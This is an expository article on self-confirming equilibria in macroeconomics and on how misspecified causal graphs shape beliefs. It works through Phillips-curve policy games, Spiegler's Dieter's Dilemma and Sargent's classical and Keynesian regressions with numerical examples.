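# Self-confirming equilibria with misspecified causal models of the economy

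## The Phillips curve, expectations and equilibrium

A self-confirming equilibrium is a steady state in which agents act optimally on beliefs that may be false but match the data their actions generate, at least in the respects they check. Macroeconomists use the idea to explain how a government or the public can keep using a wrong model of the economy without seeing data that contradict it. Inflation is a natural setting because policymakers' beliefs influence inflation, and the public's expectations influence how inflation affects employment and output.

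*A Simple Model of Monetary Policy under Phillips-Curve Causal Disagreements* (Spiegler, 2021) contains an example of the difficulty. A central bank has an inflation target τ that varies at random, and it chooses an action a in response. Inflation is π = a + ε, where ε is a random error that the bank does not control. Forecasters see a and form an inflation forecast e. They believe that inflation has two unrelated causes, the bank's action and real output y. In fact, output is a consequence of inflation and the forecast. Higher inflation raises it, and a higher forecast lowers it. The forecasters regress inflation on a and y using unlimited past data, then forecast inflation by putting the bank's latest action and the average level of output into the fitted equation.

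For example, suppose every variable is measured as a deviation from its average, anticipating inflation cancels half of its effect on output, and the random errors in inflation and output are equally variable. Spiegler's formulas then imply the fitted equation π = (2/3)a + (1/2)y. The regression itself is correct. When the bank aims 3 points above average, output is 2 points above average, and the equation correctly gives inflation of 2 + 1 = 3. But the forecasters think output is unrelated to the bank's target, so they set y to its average of zero and forecast 2.

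More data will not help the forecasters, because their coefficients are already correct for that regression. Their forecasts also affect output, and so partly determine the coefficients. If forecasters began with the correct rule, e = a, and then fitted their equation to the resulting data, they would find a coefficient of 3/4 on the bank's action. If they forecast with that equation and fitted it again, they would find 11/16, and with further repetition the coefficient converges to 2/3. At that value, the equation fits the data and the forecasts follow from it, but they are wrong whenever the bank does anything unusual.

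### The expectational Phillips curve

The Phillips curve is the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. QuantEcon's *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Inflation*, from a series of online lectures based on Thomas Sargent's 1999 book *The Conquest of American Inflation*, gives the history. In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow found the relation in US data and taught that policymakers could reduce unemployment by raising inflation, though they warned that the tradeoff would change in the longer run. Policymakers took the advice within a decade, and inflation rose, but average unemployment did not fall.

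Edmund Phelps, Milton Friedman and Robert Lucas offered the explanation that most later models use. What lowers unemployment, on their account, is inflation that people did not expect. In symbols,

U = U* − κ(π − e) + η.

In the expectational Phillips curve, U is unemployment, π is inflation and e is the inflation that the public expected. U* is the natural rate of unemployment, the average rate when inflation matches expectations. κ is the number of points by which unemployment falls for each point of unexpected inflation. The noise term η covers everything else that moves unemployment, and it averages zero. When the public expects higher inflation, the curve shifts up, and the government needs more inflation to get the same unemployment.

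Spiegler's model uses a version for output:

y = π − λe + η.

The number λ is the share of inflation's effect on output that disappears when people anticipate the inflation. At λ = 1 only surprises matter, as in the unemployment version. Below 1, even fully expected inflation raises output somewhat; the forecasters above had λ = 1/2. (The two versions measure different things, so η stands for noise in unemployment in one and noise in output in the other.)

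### Rational expectations, exogeneity and regression

The outcome now depends on how e is formed. Older models made it a mechanical function of past inflation. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found this hard to defend because a new administration with different priorities would change expectations immediately, before it had an inflation record. They instead assumed rational expectations, meaning that forecasts equal the true conditional expectations given the forecaster's information. They acknowledged that whether actual forecasts are rational was "still open to debate".

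The rational expectations assumption is that people know the true model of the economy, not just that they are sensible. Sargent has called this "communism of models" because the public and the economist use the same model. If the public forecasts rationally, inflation surprises average zero, so unemployment averages U* whatever inflation policy the government follows.

The forecasters in Spiegler's example do not share the true model, because they wrongly treat output as exogenous. Treating a variable as exogenous means assuming that it is determined outside the model and is independent of the other outside causes. An endogenous variable is one that the model itself explains. In the example, output responds to both the bank's action and the forecast. The forecasters go wrong by assuming independence. If output really were independent of the bank's action, learning about the action would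 give them no information about output, and they would be right to enter average output.

Regression will not correct an error of that kind. A population regression is the regression one would get from unlimited data, without sampling error. With one explanatory variable, its slope is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the explanatory variable. The regression gives the best linear prediction of one variable from the other in the data as generated, but its slope may differ from the effect of changing the explanatory variable.

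The Phillips curve itself makes a good illustration. Let the public forecast rationally, so that π = e + ε with ε the inflation surprise, and let e, ε and η be independent of one another. Regress unemployment on inflation and leave expectations out. The slope is

−κ · var(ε) / (var(e) + var(ε)).

If policy is steady, e never moves and the slope is −κ, the true effect of a surprise. If systematic policy varies as much as the surprises do, the slope is half that size. So the estimated trade-off depends on the policy in force while the data accumulated, and a government that changes its policy in response to the estimate will change the next estimate. A model without e in it is misspecified, meaning that it cannot match the true process under any values of its parameters, and no quantity of data reveals the missing variable by itself. (Regressing inflation on unemployment gives yet another slope,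 with consequences of its own.)

### The policy game

Kydland and Prescott used the Phillips curve to show that a government with the right model and good intentions can still produce too much inflation without reducing unemployment. Barro and Gordon (1981) modeled the same situation as a game between the policymaker and the public in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1983. Their result is the benchmark for cases where someone's model is wrong.

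Let the government choose π directly, leave out the noise, and let its loss be U² + π². It dislikes both unemployment and inflation and would like both to be zero. Taking e as given, it minimises

(U* − κ(π − e))² + π²,

and setting the derivative with respect to π to zero gives its best response:

π = κ(U* + κe) / (1 + κ²).

The public understands this rule and expects the inflation that the government will choose, so e = π in equilibrium. Substituting e = π into the best response gives π = κU*. This is the Nash outcome, in which the government takes expectations as given and the public foresees its choice. Unemployment is U*, and the loss is (1 + κ²)U*².

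Now suppose the government can commit to an inflation rate π before the public forms its expectation e. The government knows that e will equal π, so unemployment will be U* whatever rate it chooses. It therefore chooses zero inflation, which gives the Ramsey outcome, with loss U*².

QuantEcon's *The Credibility Problem* works the game with κ = 1 and U* = 5 (its payoffs are half the size of the losses here, with a minus sign). The best response is then π = (5 + e)/2, and the cases that matter are these:

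| Public expects | Government sets | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (Ramsey) | 5 | 25 |
| 0 | 2.5 (best response) | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 5 (Nash) | 5 | 50 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

The first two rows show why the economy does not stay at the better point. If the public believes a promise of zero inflation, the government's loss is 25 if it keeps the promise and 12.5 if it breaks it. The public can work this out too, so it does not believe the promise. Barro and Gordon argue that zero is not a reasonable expectation for people who know how the policymaker would respond to it. As expected inflation rises, the government gains less by exceeding it, because each further point of inflation does more harm. When expected inflation reaches 5, the government no longer gains by exceeding it.

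In the last row, a government at the Nash outcome stops inflating while the public still expects inflation of 5. Unemployment goes to 10 and the loss doubles. To avoid this, the government needs expectations to fall first, or at least together with inflation, but without commitment it has no way to lower them.

Kydland and Prescott compare this to building on a flood plain. The best result is that nobody builds there and the government puts up no dams. But unless a law forbids it, people build because they know the government will protect their houses, and the government then puts up dams because that is the sensible choice once the houses exist.

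Sargent and Söderström (2000) point out in *The conquest of American inflation* that the result requires the government to want unemployment below the natural rate. With an unemployment target of 2.5 instead of zero, Nash inflation in the example would be 2.5, and with a target of 5 the problem would disappear. Barro and Gordon justify the lower target by arguing that taxes and unemployment benefits keep the natural rate above the efficient rate.

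If the game is repeated with no known last period, a government that cares enough about the future may also keep inflation low to protect its reputation. But Sargent and Söderström regard this as a weak foundation for low inflation, since the repeated game has many equilibria and some are worse than the one-period Nash equilibrium.

Inflation can also converge to the Nash outcome without anybody solving the game. Suppose that the public expects zero inflation at first and last period's inflation thereafter, and that the government responds optimally each period. Inflation then runs 2.5, 3.75, 4.375 and so on, approaching 5.

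### Self-confirming equilibrium

Kydland and Prescott noticed something similar about governments that rely on econometrics. Standard practice was to estimate a model of the economy and choose the best policy according to it. The new policy changes how people behave, which makes the estimates wrong, so the government re-estimates the model and changes policy again. Kydland and Prescott found that for some plausible economies this procedure never settles on a policy and makes the economy less stable. In most of their examples it did settle, but on a policy that was optimal given the estimates and worse than the best available.

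Macroeconomists, following Sargent, call a resting point of this sort a self-confirming equilibrium. In the numerical example, suppose the government is unaware of the role of expectations and believes U = 10 − π. It minimises U² + π² under that belief by setting inflation at 5 on average. The public forecasts inflation of 5 and unemployment averages 5, which is consistent with the government's belief. Small random surprises in inflation do not expose the error either, because with e constant at 5 the true Phillips curve is U = 10 − π, apart from noise. According to QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, the government's only mistake is to treat the public's expectation as something that its own rule cannot change.

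That mistake concerns a policy the government never tries. It thinks zero inflation would bring unemployment of 10 percent. It would be right if it made the change by surprise, as the last row of the table shows. But if it committed to zero inflation and the public believed it, unemployment would be 5 percent. The data from a steady policy of 5 percent inflation don't include such a commitment, and they never will, because the government believes it would raise unemployment.

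The concept came from game theory. In *Comportamento razionale ed equilibrio nei giochi e nelle situazioni sociali*, an annotated abstract of a 1987 undergraduate thesis, Battigalli (2012) credits the thesis with the first game-theoretic analysis of "conjectural equilibrium", a closely related idea. The current name comes from *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993), which defines it as a situation where each player's strategy is a best response to the player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct along the path of play. Beliefs about positions that play never reaches can be wrong, since nobody observes what happens there.

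Levine and Fudenberg's players have correct beliefs about everything that happens in equilibrium. Macroeconomic applications relax this requirement slightly. A government that runs a regression checks only that its equation is right on average and that the errors are uncorrelated with the explanatory variables. Two models can both pass such a test on the same economy and recommend different policies. Spiegler's forecasters also pass a test of this kind, but they would fail a stricter one because their errors rise with the bank's action.

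### Biased rules and systematic bias

One reason they might not plot it is that their forecasts are right on average. In the example they forecast 2 when the bank aims for 3, and −2 when it aims for −3 (again as deviations from average), so the errors cancel. They are using a biased rule, meaning one that responds wrongly to what the forecaster observes even though its errors average out. This differs from systematic bias, where the average forecast error is not zero.

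Being right on average is only part of having rational expectations, though people often conflate the two. Spiegler's *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* cites a definition by Sargent under which outcomes do not differ regularly or predictably from what people expected, and errors are not persistently too high or too low. Rational expectations in the full sense also require a correct perception of how all the relevant variables move together, which someone can lack even when their average error is zero.

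The two failings also give a central bank different opportunities. When λ = 1 in the output curve, only surprises affect output, so average output equals average inflation minus the average forecast. The bank can therefore raise average output only if the public has a systematic bias and underestimates inflation on average. If the public's rule is biased but not systematically, the bank's gains in some periods are offset by losses in others.

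A biased rule still matters to a bank that dislikes fluctuations. With λ = 1/2, as in the opening example, correct forecasts would leave output 1.5 points above average when the bank aims 3 points high and 1.5 points below when it aims 3 points low. With the sluggish forecasts, output is 2 points above or below average instead. Average output does not change, but the average squared deviation across the two cases rises from 2.25 to 4. A bank that minimises squared deviations will therefore follow its own inflation target less closely than it would under correct forecasts.

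## How a wrong causal graph shapes beliefs and data

The sluggish forecasts in the opening example come from a wrong belief about what causes what. Economists usually represent such a belief as a causal graph, or directed acyclic graph (DAG). Each arrow in the graph means that one variable directly causes another, and the arrows never form a loop. Judea Pearl developed the method in statistics and computer science in the 1980s. Spiegler's *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2016) brought it into economics to model people who have the causes wrong but still fit their model to good data.

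### What the arrows mean

In the true graph of the monetary example, the inflation target τ has an arrow to the bank's action a. The action has arrows to inflation π and the forecast e, which both have arrows to output y. There is no arrow from τ to π because the target affects inflation only through the bank's action. The arrows don't show the size or sign of each effect, so anyone using the graph has to learn these from data.

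The substantive assumptions in a causal graph are its missing arrows. Once you know a variable's direct causes, its more distant causes provide no further information about it. For example, someone who knows the bank's action, a, can ignore τ when predicting inflation, π. A variable with no arrow pointing into it is exogenous. In the forecasters' graph, a → π ← y, the bank's action and output, y, are both exogenous.

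The graph cannot contain loops, but many economic relations are circular. For example, income raises consumption, and consumption raises income. Economists usually handle this by giving each period its own variables, so that this year's income affects next year's consumption. In a static model, they can instead solve the equations that form the loop and write its variables as functions of the outside causes.

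### Fitting the graph to data

Any joint distribution of three variables X, Y and Z satisfies

P(X, Y, Z) = P(X) · P(Y | X) · P(Z | X, Y).

Someone who believes in the chain X → Y → Z thinks X affects Z only through Y, and so replaces the last term with P(Z | Y). The same shortcut works for any graph G. If p is the true distribution, the belief of a person who fits G to unlimited data is

p_G(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(xᵢ | the direct causes of xᵢ in G).

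Every factor on the right of this factorization formula is a true conditional probability, which the person has measured correctly. If the graph is wrong, the product can still differ from p, because the person has left out causes that belong in some of the factors.

In their survey *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) fit a correct and an incorrect causal graph to the same 16 invented observations. Each variable is 0 or 1, and the true graph is X → Y ← Z.

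| X | Z | Observations | Of these, Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Someone with the right graph learns that Y is 1 three quarters of the time if either X or Z is 1, and one quarter of the time otherwise. X and Z are independent.

An analyst who fits the chain X → Y → Z to the table correctly estimates that Y = 1 in 50 percent of the observations with X = 0 and 75 percent of those with X = 1. The analyst also correctly estimates that Z = 1 in 60 percent of the observations with Y = 1 and 33 percent of those with Y = 0. But combining these estimates along the chain gives a 53 percent chance that Z = 1 when X = 1 and a 47 percent chance when X = 0. In the table, the chance is 50 percent in both cases.

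The combination would be valid if X carried no information about Z once Y was known, as the chain assumes. But among the ten observations with Y = 1, Z is 1 in three of the four where X is 0 and in three of the six where X is 1. X is informative here because if X did not produce Y, then Z probably did.

Errors of this sort can be large. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a result by Eliaz and co-authors (2020) about jointly normal variables, using an example from medical research. Suppose salt intake and longevity are uncorrelated, but a researcher assumes the causal chain salt → blood pressure → longevity. The inferred correlation between salt and longevity is the product of the two correlations along the chain. Because salt and longevity are uncorrelated, the squares of those two correlations add up to at most 1, so their product can be at most 0.5. If the researcher can choose more intermediate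 markers and build longer chains, the inferred correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1.

Extra arrows, by contrast, do not distort beliefs when data are unlimited. A person who adds a nonexistent effect to the true graph will estimate it to be zero. Beliefs are distorted only if the person has ruled out some real dependence in advance.

### Two readings of the graph

The graph might describe a layperson's story about the economy, an interpretation that Spiegler connects with psychological work on causal reasoning. Under this interpretation, people cannot track how a dozen variables move together. They learn a few correlations that their story highlights and use the story to combine them.

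The causal graph might also describe a professional forecaster's equations, one for each variable, with that variable's supposed direct causes on the right-hand side. The system is recursive, meaning that one can solve the equations in order without going back. Spiegler imagines a forecaster who adjusts the form of each equation until it fits perfectly but never changes which variables are on the right. If all the variables are jointly normal, each equation is an ordinary linear regression, and the forecaster's mistake is to assume that the noise terms in different equations are independent.

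A person who considers every distribution compatible with the graph and updates by Bayes' rule also arrives at the belief p_G as data accumulate, so neither reading requires careless statistics.

It is less clear why anyone would keep the wrong graph. A forecaster who wanted only to predict inflation from the bank's action could tabulate the two without a model. Spiegler replies that forecasters use one model to answer many "what if" questions and to give clients a story along with the number. They know that the model simplifies, so its errors do not alarm them. That seems a fair description of how large forecasting models are used, but it is less convincing for someone who repeatedly makes the same decision and cares about a single outcome.

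### When two graphs give the same belief

Different graphs sometimes lead to identical beliefs. The simplest case is X → Y and Y → X. Since P(X) · P(Y | X) equals P(Y) · P(X | Y), a person who fits either graph to the same data gets the same joint distribution.

Verma and Pearl gave a test for larger graphs. Two graphs give the same belief for every possible distribution if and only if they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and have the same unlinked common effects. An unlinked common effect (v-collider) is a pattern in which two causes of a third variable have no arrow between them. The chain X → Y → Z, the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z therefore all give the same belief. X → Y ← Z links the same pairs but can give a different belief, because it has an unlinked common effect at Y.

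Unlinked common effects produce a pattern in the data that distinguishes them from chains and forks. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of a university that admits students either for their ability or for their parents' donations. Even if ability and wealth are unrelated in the population, they are negatively related among the students, because those with rich parents needed less ability to get in. A chain or a fork produces the opposite pattern, in which the two outer variables are related overall but unrelated once the middle one is held fixed.

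A wrong graph is as good as the true one for prediction if the two are equivalent in this sense, but it may not be as good for choosing an action. When people set a variable themselves, its usual causes no longer determine it, so to work out the effect they must delete the arrows that point into it. Equivalent graphs can differ in those arrows, so they can imply different effects for the same action.

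*Subjective Causality in Choice* (Ellis and Thysen, 2022) includes an example with 80 simulated patients. A doctor considers a drug for Alzheimer's disease that is known to reduce plaque in the brain. The data also record tangles, another sign of the disease.

| | Patients | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| No plaque, no tangles | 30 | 60% |
| Plaque, no tangles | 10 | 70% |
| No plaque, tangles | 10 | 20% |
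| Plaque, tangles | 30 | 30% |

A doctor who thinks that plaque causes tangles should compare all patients with plaque to all patients without it. Of those without plaque, 50 percent are healthy, against 40 percent of those with it, so removing plaque looks beneficial. A doctor who thinks that tangles cause plaque should instead compare patients with and without plaque separately among those who have tangles and those who don't. In both groups, the share of healthy patients is 10 percentage points higher among those with plaque, so removing plaque looks harmful.

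If all three variables are directly linked to one another on both views, no common effect has unlinked causes, so the two graphs are equivalent. Two doctors who held these views would agree on the chance that any given patient in the records is healthy but still disagree about the drug, and more records of the same kind would not settle their disagreement.

A person needs the true graph to be right about every conceivable intervention, but someone who chooses only one action needs less. Spiegler gives a condition for a person who observes nothing before acting. In the person's graph, or in an equivalent one, the action and the outcomes the person cares about must all have direct links to one another and no causes outside the group. Otherwise, the person misjudges the action's effects under some true distribution.

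### Actions that generate the data

So far we have taken the data as given. But people often use data that they helped to produce, as the inflation forecasters did, or that others with the same beliefs helped to produce.

Spiegler calls the steady state of this process a personal equilibrium. In it, every action the agent uses is optimal under the belief obtained by fitting the agent's causal graph to the data those actions produce. Spiegler also assumes that the agent takes every other action by mistake with a probability close to zero, so there are always some data on what follows each one. With finitely many actions, a personal equilibrium always exists, but the agent may have to randomize between actions, which an ordinary decision-maker never needs to do.

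### The Dieter's Dilemma

Spiegler (2017) works through his standard example, the Dieter's Dilemma, with numbers in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*. A woman repeatedly decides whether to take a dietary supplement. Half the time she has a disease, whether or not she takes the supplement, and the disease lowers her utility by 1. Its symptom, an abnormal level of some chemical in her blood, is harmless in itself and appears exactly when she has the disease and has not taken the supplement. The supplement only hides the symptom, and since it costs something, she would do best never to take it.

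The true graph is supplement → symptom ← disease. The decision-maker believes supplement → symptom → disease, mistaking the symptom for a cause of the disease. Both graphs link the same pairs of variables, but only the true graph has two unlinked variables that directly affect a third, so the graphs are not equivalent.

Let α be the fraction of the time that she takes the supplement. Her graph tells her to measure how the supplement affects the symptom, and how health goes with the symptom. She finds that

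- P(no symptom | supplement) = 1
- P(no symptom | no supplement) = 1/2
- P(healthy | symptom) = 0
- P(healthy | no symptom) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5α) = 1 / (1 + α)

The last line depends on her own behavior. The symptom is absent whenever she is healthy (half the time) and whenever she is ill but has taken the supplement (a fraction 0.5α of the time). As she takes the supplement more often, the absence of the symptom becomes weaker evidence that she is healthy.

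Following her graph, she multiplies the probabilities along the chain. With the supplement her chance of being healthy appears to be 1/(1 + α), and without it half of that. The perceived benefit is therefore

1/(1 + α) − 0.5/(1 + α) = 0.5/(1 + α).

The true benefit is zero. Suppose the supplement costs 1/3.

| Share of the time she takes it | Perceived chance of health with it | Perceived chance without it | Perceived benefit | Best choice at cost 1/3 |
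|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Take it |
| Half | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Either |
| Always | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Do not take it |

If she never takes the supplement, the symptom is a perfect indicator of the disease. She concludes that preventing the symptom would keep her healthy, which seems well worth the supplement's cost of 1/3, so she starts taking it. If she always takes it, she is ill half the time without any symptom, and the supplement no longer seems worth the money, so neither habit can last. The perceived benefit stays above zero in the second case because on the rare occasions when she forgets the supplement, the symptom still appears only with the disease.

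When the cost c is between 1/4 and 1/2, the perceived benefit equals the cost in equilibrium, which gives α = (1 − 2c)/(2c). For example, α is one half when c is 1/3. She always takes the supplement if c is below 1/4 and never does if c is above 1/2. α can also be interpreted as the share of people who take it, since the data in Spiegler's 2016 article can come from earlier decision-makers.

In a hundred typical periods at the equilibrium, she takes the supplement in fifty and goes without it in fifty, and she is ill in twenty-five of each. The symptom is absent in seventy-five periods, and she is healthy in fifty of those, so she perceives a two-thirds chance of being healthy when the symptom is absent. Her estimate of the chance of being healthy is too high with the supplement and too low without it, but the two average out to the correct one half. This always happens when no variable in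 the graph has two direct causes that are unlinked.

She could see from the data that her graph is wrong if she made the right comparison. The graph implies that once she knows whether she has the symptom, knowing whether she took the supplement should not further help her predict the disease. But among the periods without the symptom, she is ill half the time if she took the supplement and never if she did not. Comparing her health with and without the supplement would also show her that it is useless.

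This is the obvious weakness of the example, and Spiegler has two answers. The dieter's model directs her attention to some correlations and away from others, and the data she needs may not be available. Spiegler (2014), in the working-paper version of *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, considers someone with a huge spreadsheet in which every row is missing one of two entries. In the dieter's case, some rows would record the supplement and the symptom, and others the symptom and the disease, but none would record the supplement and the disease together. If she fills each gap by drawing from the relation she can observe, the completed spreadsheet fits the chain supplement → symptom → disease exactly. She arrives at the wrong graph by handling incomplete records in a natural way, without being dogmatic. The second answer seems better because it explains why she never compares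 the supplement with the disease directly.

Being willing to change models does not always help either. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who starts with several possible causal models and updates their probabilities based on what happens. In one example, she keeps her false beliefs forever, because the action she thinks best produces evidence that agrees perfectly with them.

Unlike the government in the previous section, which misjudged a policy it had never tried, the dieter has tried both actions many times and has plenty of data on each. Her beliefs about them are still wrong, and they persist because she checks only the relations in her graph.

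### The same error in fiscal policy

Spiegler's 2014 paper applies the same arithmetic to a government that chooses between austerity and fiscal expansion. Growth is high or low with equal probability, whatever the government does. Public debt is high only when expansion coincides with low growth. The government values growth and the social programs that expansion pays for. It does not care about debt in itself, so it should always choose expansion.

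The government believes that debt causes low growth, when in fact low growth causes debt. Austerity corresponds to the supplement, and high debt to the symptom. If the government puts more than twice as much weight on growth as on social programs, permanent expansion is not an equilibrium, because the data from years of expansion show high debt alongside low growth and the government concludes that austerity would raise growth. When the weight on growth is between two and four times the weight on social programs, the government alternates between the two policies. At four times or more, permanent austerity is an equilibrium.

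### Feedback that limits or reinforces the error

In both examples, the feedback reduces the loss. If the dieter had learned from the records of people who never take the supplement, she would think it worth 0.5 and take it every time, losing 1/3 per period. Learning from her own records, she takes it half the time and loses 1/6 per period. Over all possible costs, her maximum loss falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

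Spiegler (2025), in *Behavioral Causal Inference*, finds a similar effect for a related mistake, in which people control for the wrong variables when estimating the effects of their actions. Different types of people use different controls, and their choices together produce the data. If, for any two types, one uses all of the other's controls, equilibrium drastically reduces the largest possible loss from this mistake.

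Feedback can also reinforce an error. Ellis and Thysen describe a firm that thinks only education determines its workers' productivity. Suppose education is correlated with productivity among majority workers but not among minority workers. The more majority workers the firm hires, the higher the return to education appears in its records. If majority workers are also better educated, the firm then hires more of them.

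### When there is no feedback

Some agents with wrong graphs face no such loop, because changing how often they take each action would not change their beliefs about what the actions lead to. Spiegler calls this property consequentialist rationality. These agents face an ordinary decision problem, though their beliefs about the consequences may be wrong.

This property holds if, in the true graph, every variable that the agent does not regard as a direct consequence of the action is independent of the action given the causes that the agent assigns to that variable. The dieter fails this check because she believes that the symptom is the only direct cause of the disease, but the supplement and the disease are related given the symptom. If she had believed that the supplement directly affected the disease, she would have compared her health with and without the supplement, found no difference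 and stopped buying it.

A buyer's problem in the 2014 paper can be used to compare a buyer who gets feedback with one who doesn't. A seller knows what an object is worth to him and accepts any bid of at least that amount. The object is worth somewhat more to the buyer. Suppose the seller's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the buyer's is always 0.3 higher. A low bid attracts only sellers with poor objects, and a buyer who understands this bids 0.3.

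The first buyer ignores the link between the seller's value and the price the seller will accept. He expects average quality, a seller's value of 0.5, whatever he bids, so he bids 0.4. That is too much, but his past bids don't affect his estimate of quality, so he keeps bidding 0.4.

Another buyer estimates quality from the objects he has actually bought. If he has been bidding 0.4, their average value to the sellers was 0.2, so he lowers his bid to 0.25. He then gets even worse objects and lowers it again. His bids approach 0.2, where the quality he observes makes his bid look optimal. That bid is too low, and it earns him the same average profit as the buyer who bids 0.4, who also errs, though without this feedback.

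*Robust Personal Equilibrium Effects in Misspecified Causal Models* (Carbajal and Nachbar, 2025) shows that the loop does not depend on conveniently chosen numbers. As Ambuehl and colleagues report the result, when consequentialist rationality fails, the agent's behavior affects the agent's beliefs for all but a measure-zero set of the distributions consistent with the true graph. The exceptions need probabilities that cancel exactly, and almost any small change to them restores the feedback. The theorem does not determine how strong the feedback is, which depends on the particular economy.

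## A government that estimates the Phillips curve in the wrong direction

A government that believes U = 10 − π sets inflation at 5 percent and sees data consistent with its belief. In chapter 7 of *The Conquest of American Inflation*, Sargent has the government estimate this relationship by least squares from data that its own policy helped to produce. The outcome depends on whether the government regresses unemployment on inflation or inflation on unemployment. In Sargent's numerical example, inflation averages 5 percent with the first regression and 10 percent with the second, while unemployment averages 5 percent with both.

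### The model

The government chooses a, the part of inflation it controls, and actual inflation is π = a + ε. The public understands the government's policy, so it forecasts e = a, and its forecast error is the surprise ε. The expectational Phillips curve then reduces to U = U* − κε + η. The surprise ε and the noise η are independent and have mean zero, with variances σ²_ε and σ²_η.

The government does not know this curve. It believes in a fixed relation,

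U = c − sπ + noise,

where c is unemployment at zero inflation and s is the number of points by which each point of inflation lowers unemployment. Expectations do not appear in it. As in the policy game, the government minimises the expected value of U² + π².

QuantEcon gives four conditions for a self-confirming equilibrium in this economy:

1. The government's choice of a minimises expected U² + π² according to its own equation.
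2. The public forecasts as well as anyone could, so e = a.
3. The true Phillips curve generates unemployment.
4. The government's c and s are the values that least squares produces from unlimited data on this economy.

The government can meet the last condition in two ways. In the classical fit, it regresses unemployment on inflation and reads off c and s. In the Keynesian fit, it regresses inflation on unemployment, obtains π = d − tU, and rearranges the equation to put unemployment on the left, which gives s = 1/t and c = d/t. The names refer to the classical view of the Phillips curve, in which inflation moves unemployment, and the Keynesian view, in which unemployment moves inflation. The true economy is classical in both cases.

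Sargent's full model also allows shocks that persist from one period to the next. Without persistence, the government faces the same one-period problem every time, and both equilibria can be worked out by hand.

### Solving for inflation

Under the government's equation, the expected loss is (c − sa)² + a², plus some variances that do not depend on a. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

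a = sc / (1 + s²).

A least-squares line passes through the averages of the data, and rearranging the equation does not change that. Average unemployment is U*, because surprises average zero, and average inflation is a. So U* = c − sa. Putting c = U* + sa into the policy rule gives a(1 + s²) = sU* + s²a, and therefore

a = sU*.

For both fits, average inflation is the natural rate multiplied by s, the amount of unemployment that the government thinks a point of inflation removes, so we only need to find s.

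Since the government always chooses the same a, only the surprise moves inflation around its average. The data therefore have

- var(π) = σ²_ε
- var(U) = κ²σ²_ε + σ²_η
- cov(U, π) = −κσ²_ε

None of these depends on the level of a, so each fit gives a single value of s and a single equilibrium.

The classical slope is cov(U, π)/var(π) = −κ, so s = κ and average inflation is κU*, the Nash outcome. The intercept c is (1 + κ²)U*.

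For the Keynesian fit, the slope is cov(U, π)/var(U), so

t = κσ²_ε / (κ²σ²_ε + σ²_η).

Inverting this gives s = κ(1 + σ²_η/(κ²σ²_ε)), and average inflation is

a = κU*(1 + σ²_η/(κ²σ²_ε)).

This is above the Nash rate whenever unemployment contains any noise of its own. With Sargent's values, κ = 1, U* = 5 and equal variances, the two equilibria look like this (the losses leave out the noise):

| | Classical fit | Keynesian fit |
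|---|---|---|
| Estimated equation | U = 10 − π | π = 12.5 − 0.5U |
| Believed trade-off | U = 10 − π | U = 25 − 2π |
| Average inflation | 5 | 10 |
| Average unemployment | 5 | 5 |
| Loss | 50 | 125 |

The Ramsey outcome, with zero inflation, has a loss of 25.

Sargent and Söderström describe the Keynesian government's curve as flatter than the classical one because they draw inflation on the vertical axis. Inflation then falls by half a point for each additional point of unemployment along the Keynesian line, U = 25 − 2π, and by a full point along the classical line, U = 10 − π. With unemployment on the vertical axis, the Keynesian line is the steeper of the two. It is safer to compare how much unemployment the government thinks it can remove with one point of inflation, which is 2 points in the Keynesian case and 1 in the classical.

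### Where the extra inflation comes from

A small example shows why the Keynesian government overestimates the trade-off. Suppose the surprise and the noise are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the public expects inflation of 10. Four combinations are equally likely:

| Surprise ε | Noise η | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 11 | 5 |
| +1 | −1 | 11 | 3 |
| −1 | +1 | 9 | 7 |
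| −1 | −1 | 9 | 5 |

The government looks up average inflation at each level of unemployment. It is 11 when unemployment is 3, 10 when unemployment is 5 and 9 when unemployment is 7, which is the line π = 12.5 − 0.5U. The government concludes that it can lower unemployment by 2 points by raising inflation one point. But when unemployment was 3, the inflation surprise had lowered it by only one point and good luck by the other. The government mistakenly attributes both points to inflation.

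The more unemployment moves for reasons unrelated to inflation, the more of this chance movement the government attributes to inflation. If inflation surprises have a standard deviation of 0.3, average inflation is 5.1 percent when the noise in unemployment has a standard deviation of 0.05, 10 percent when it is 0.3, and 61 percent when it is 1. The formula also implies that a government with better control of inflation does worse. Halving the standard deviation of the surprises in Sargent's example raises average inflation from 10 to 25 percent, because inflation surprises then account for less of the movement in unemployment. These numbers shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because they assume that the government always trusts a straight-line Phillips curve, however far it has to extend the line.

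The classical value of s equals the Keynesian value multiplied by r², the squared correlation between unemployment and inflation. In Sargent's example, r² is one half, which is why inflation doubles.

Sargent and Söderström attribute the worse Keynesian outcome to the classical fit being closer to the economy they assume to be true. That explains why the classical fit produces exactly the Nash outcome. But because r² can't exceed 1, a government that uses the Keynesian fit will choose higher inflation than one that uses the classical fit on the same variances and covariance, even if unemployment actually moves inflation. In that case, the Keynesian fit would find the true trade-off and the classical fit would understate it.

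### What each fit treats as exogenous

The two fits correspond to the causal graphs π → U and U → π, and each treats its explanatory variable as exogenous. The classical government assumes that the other causes of unemployment are unrelated to inflation. This is true in equilibrium because expectations are constant and the noise η is independent of the surprise ε.

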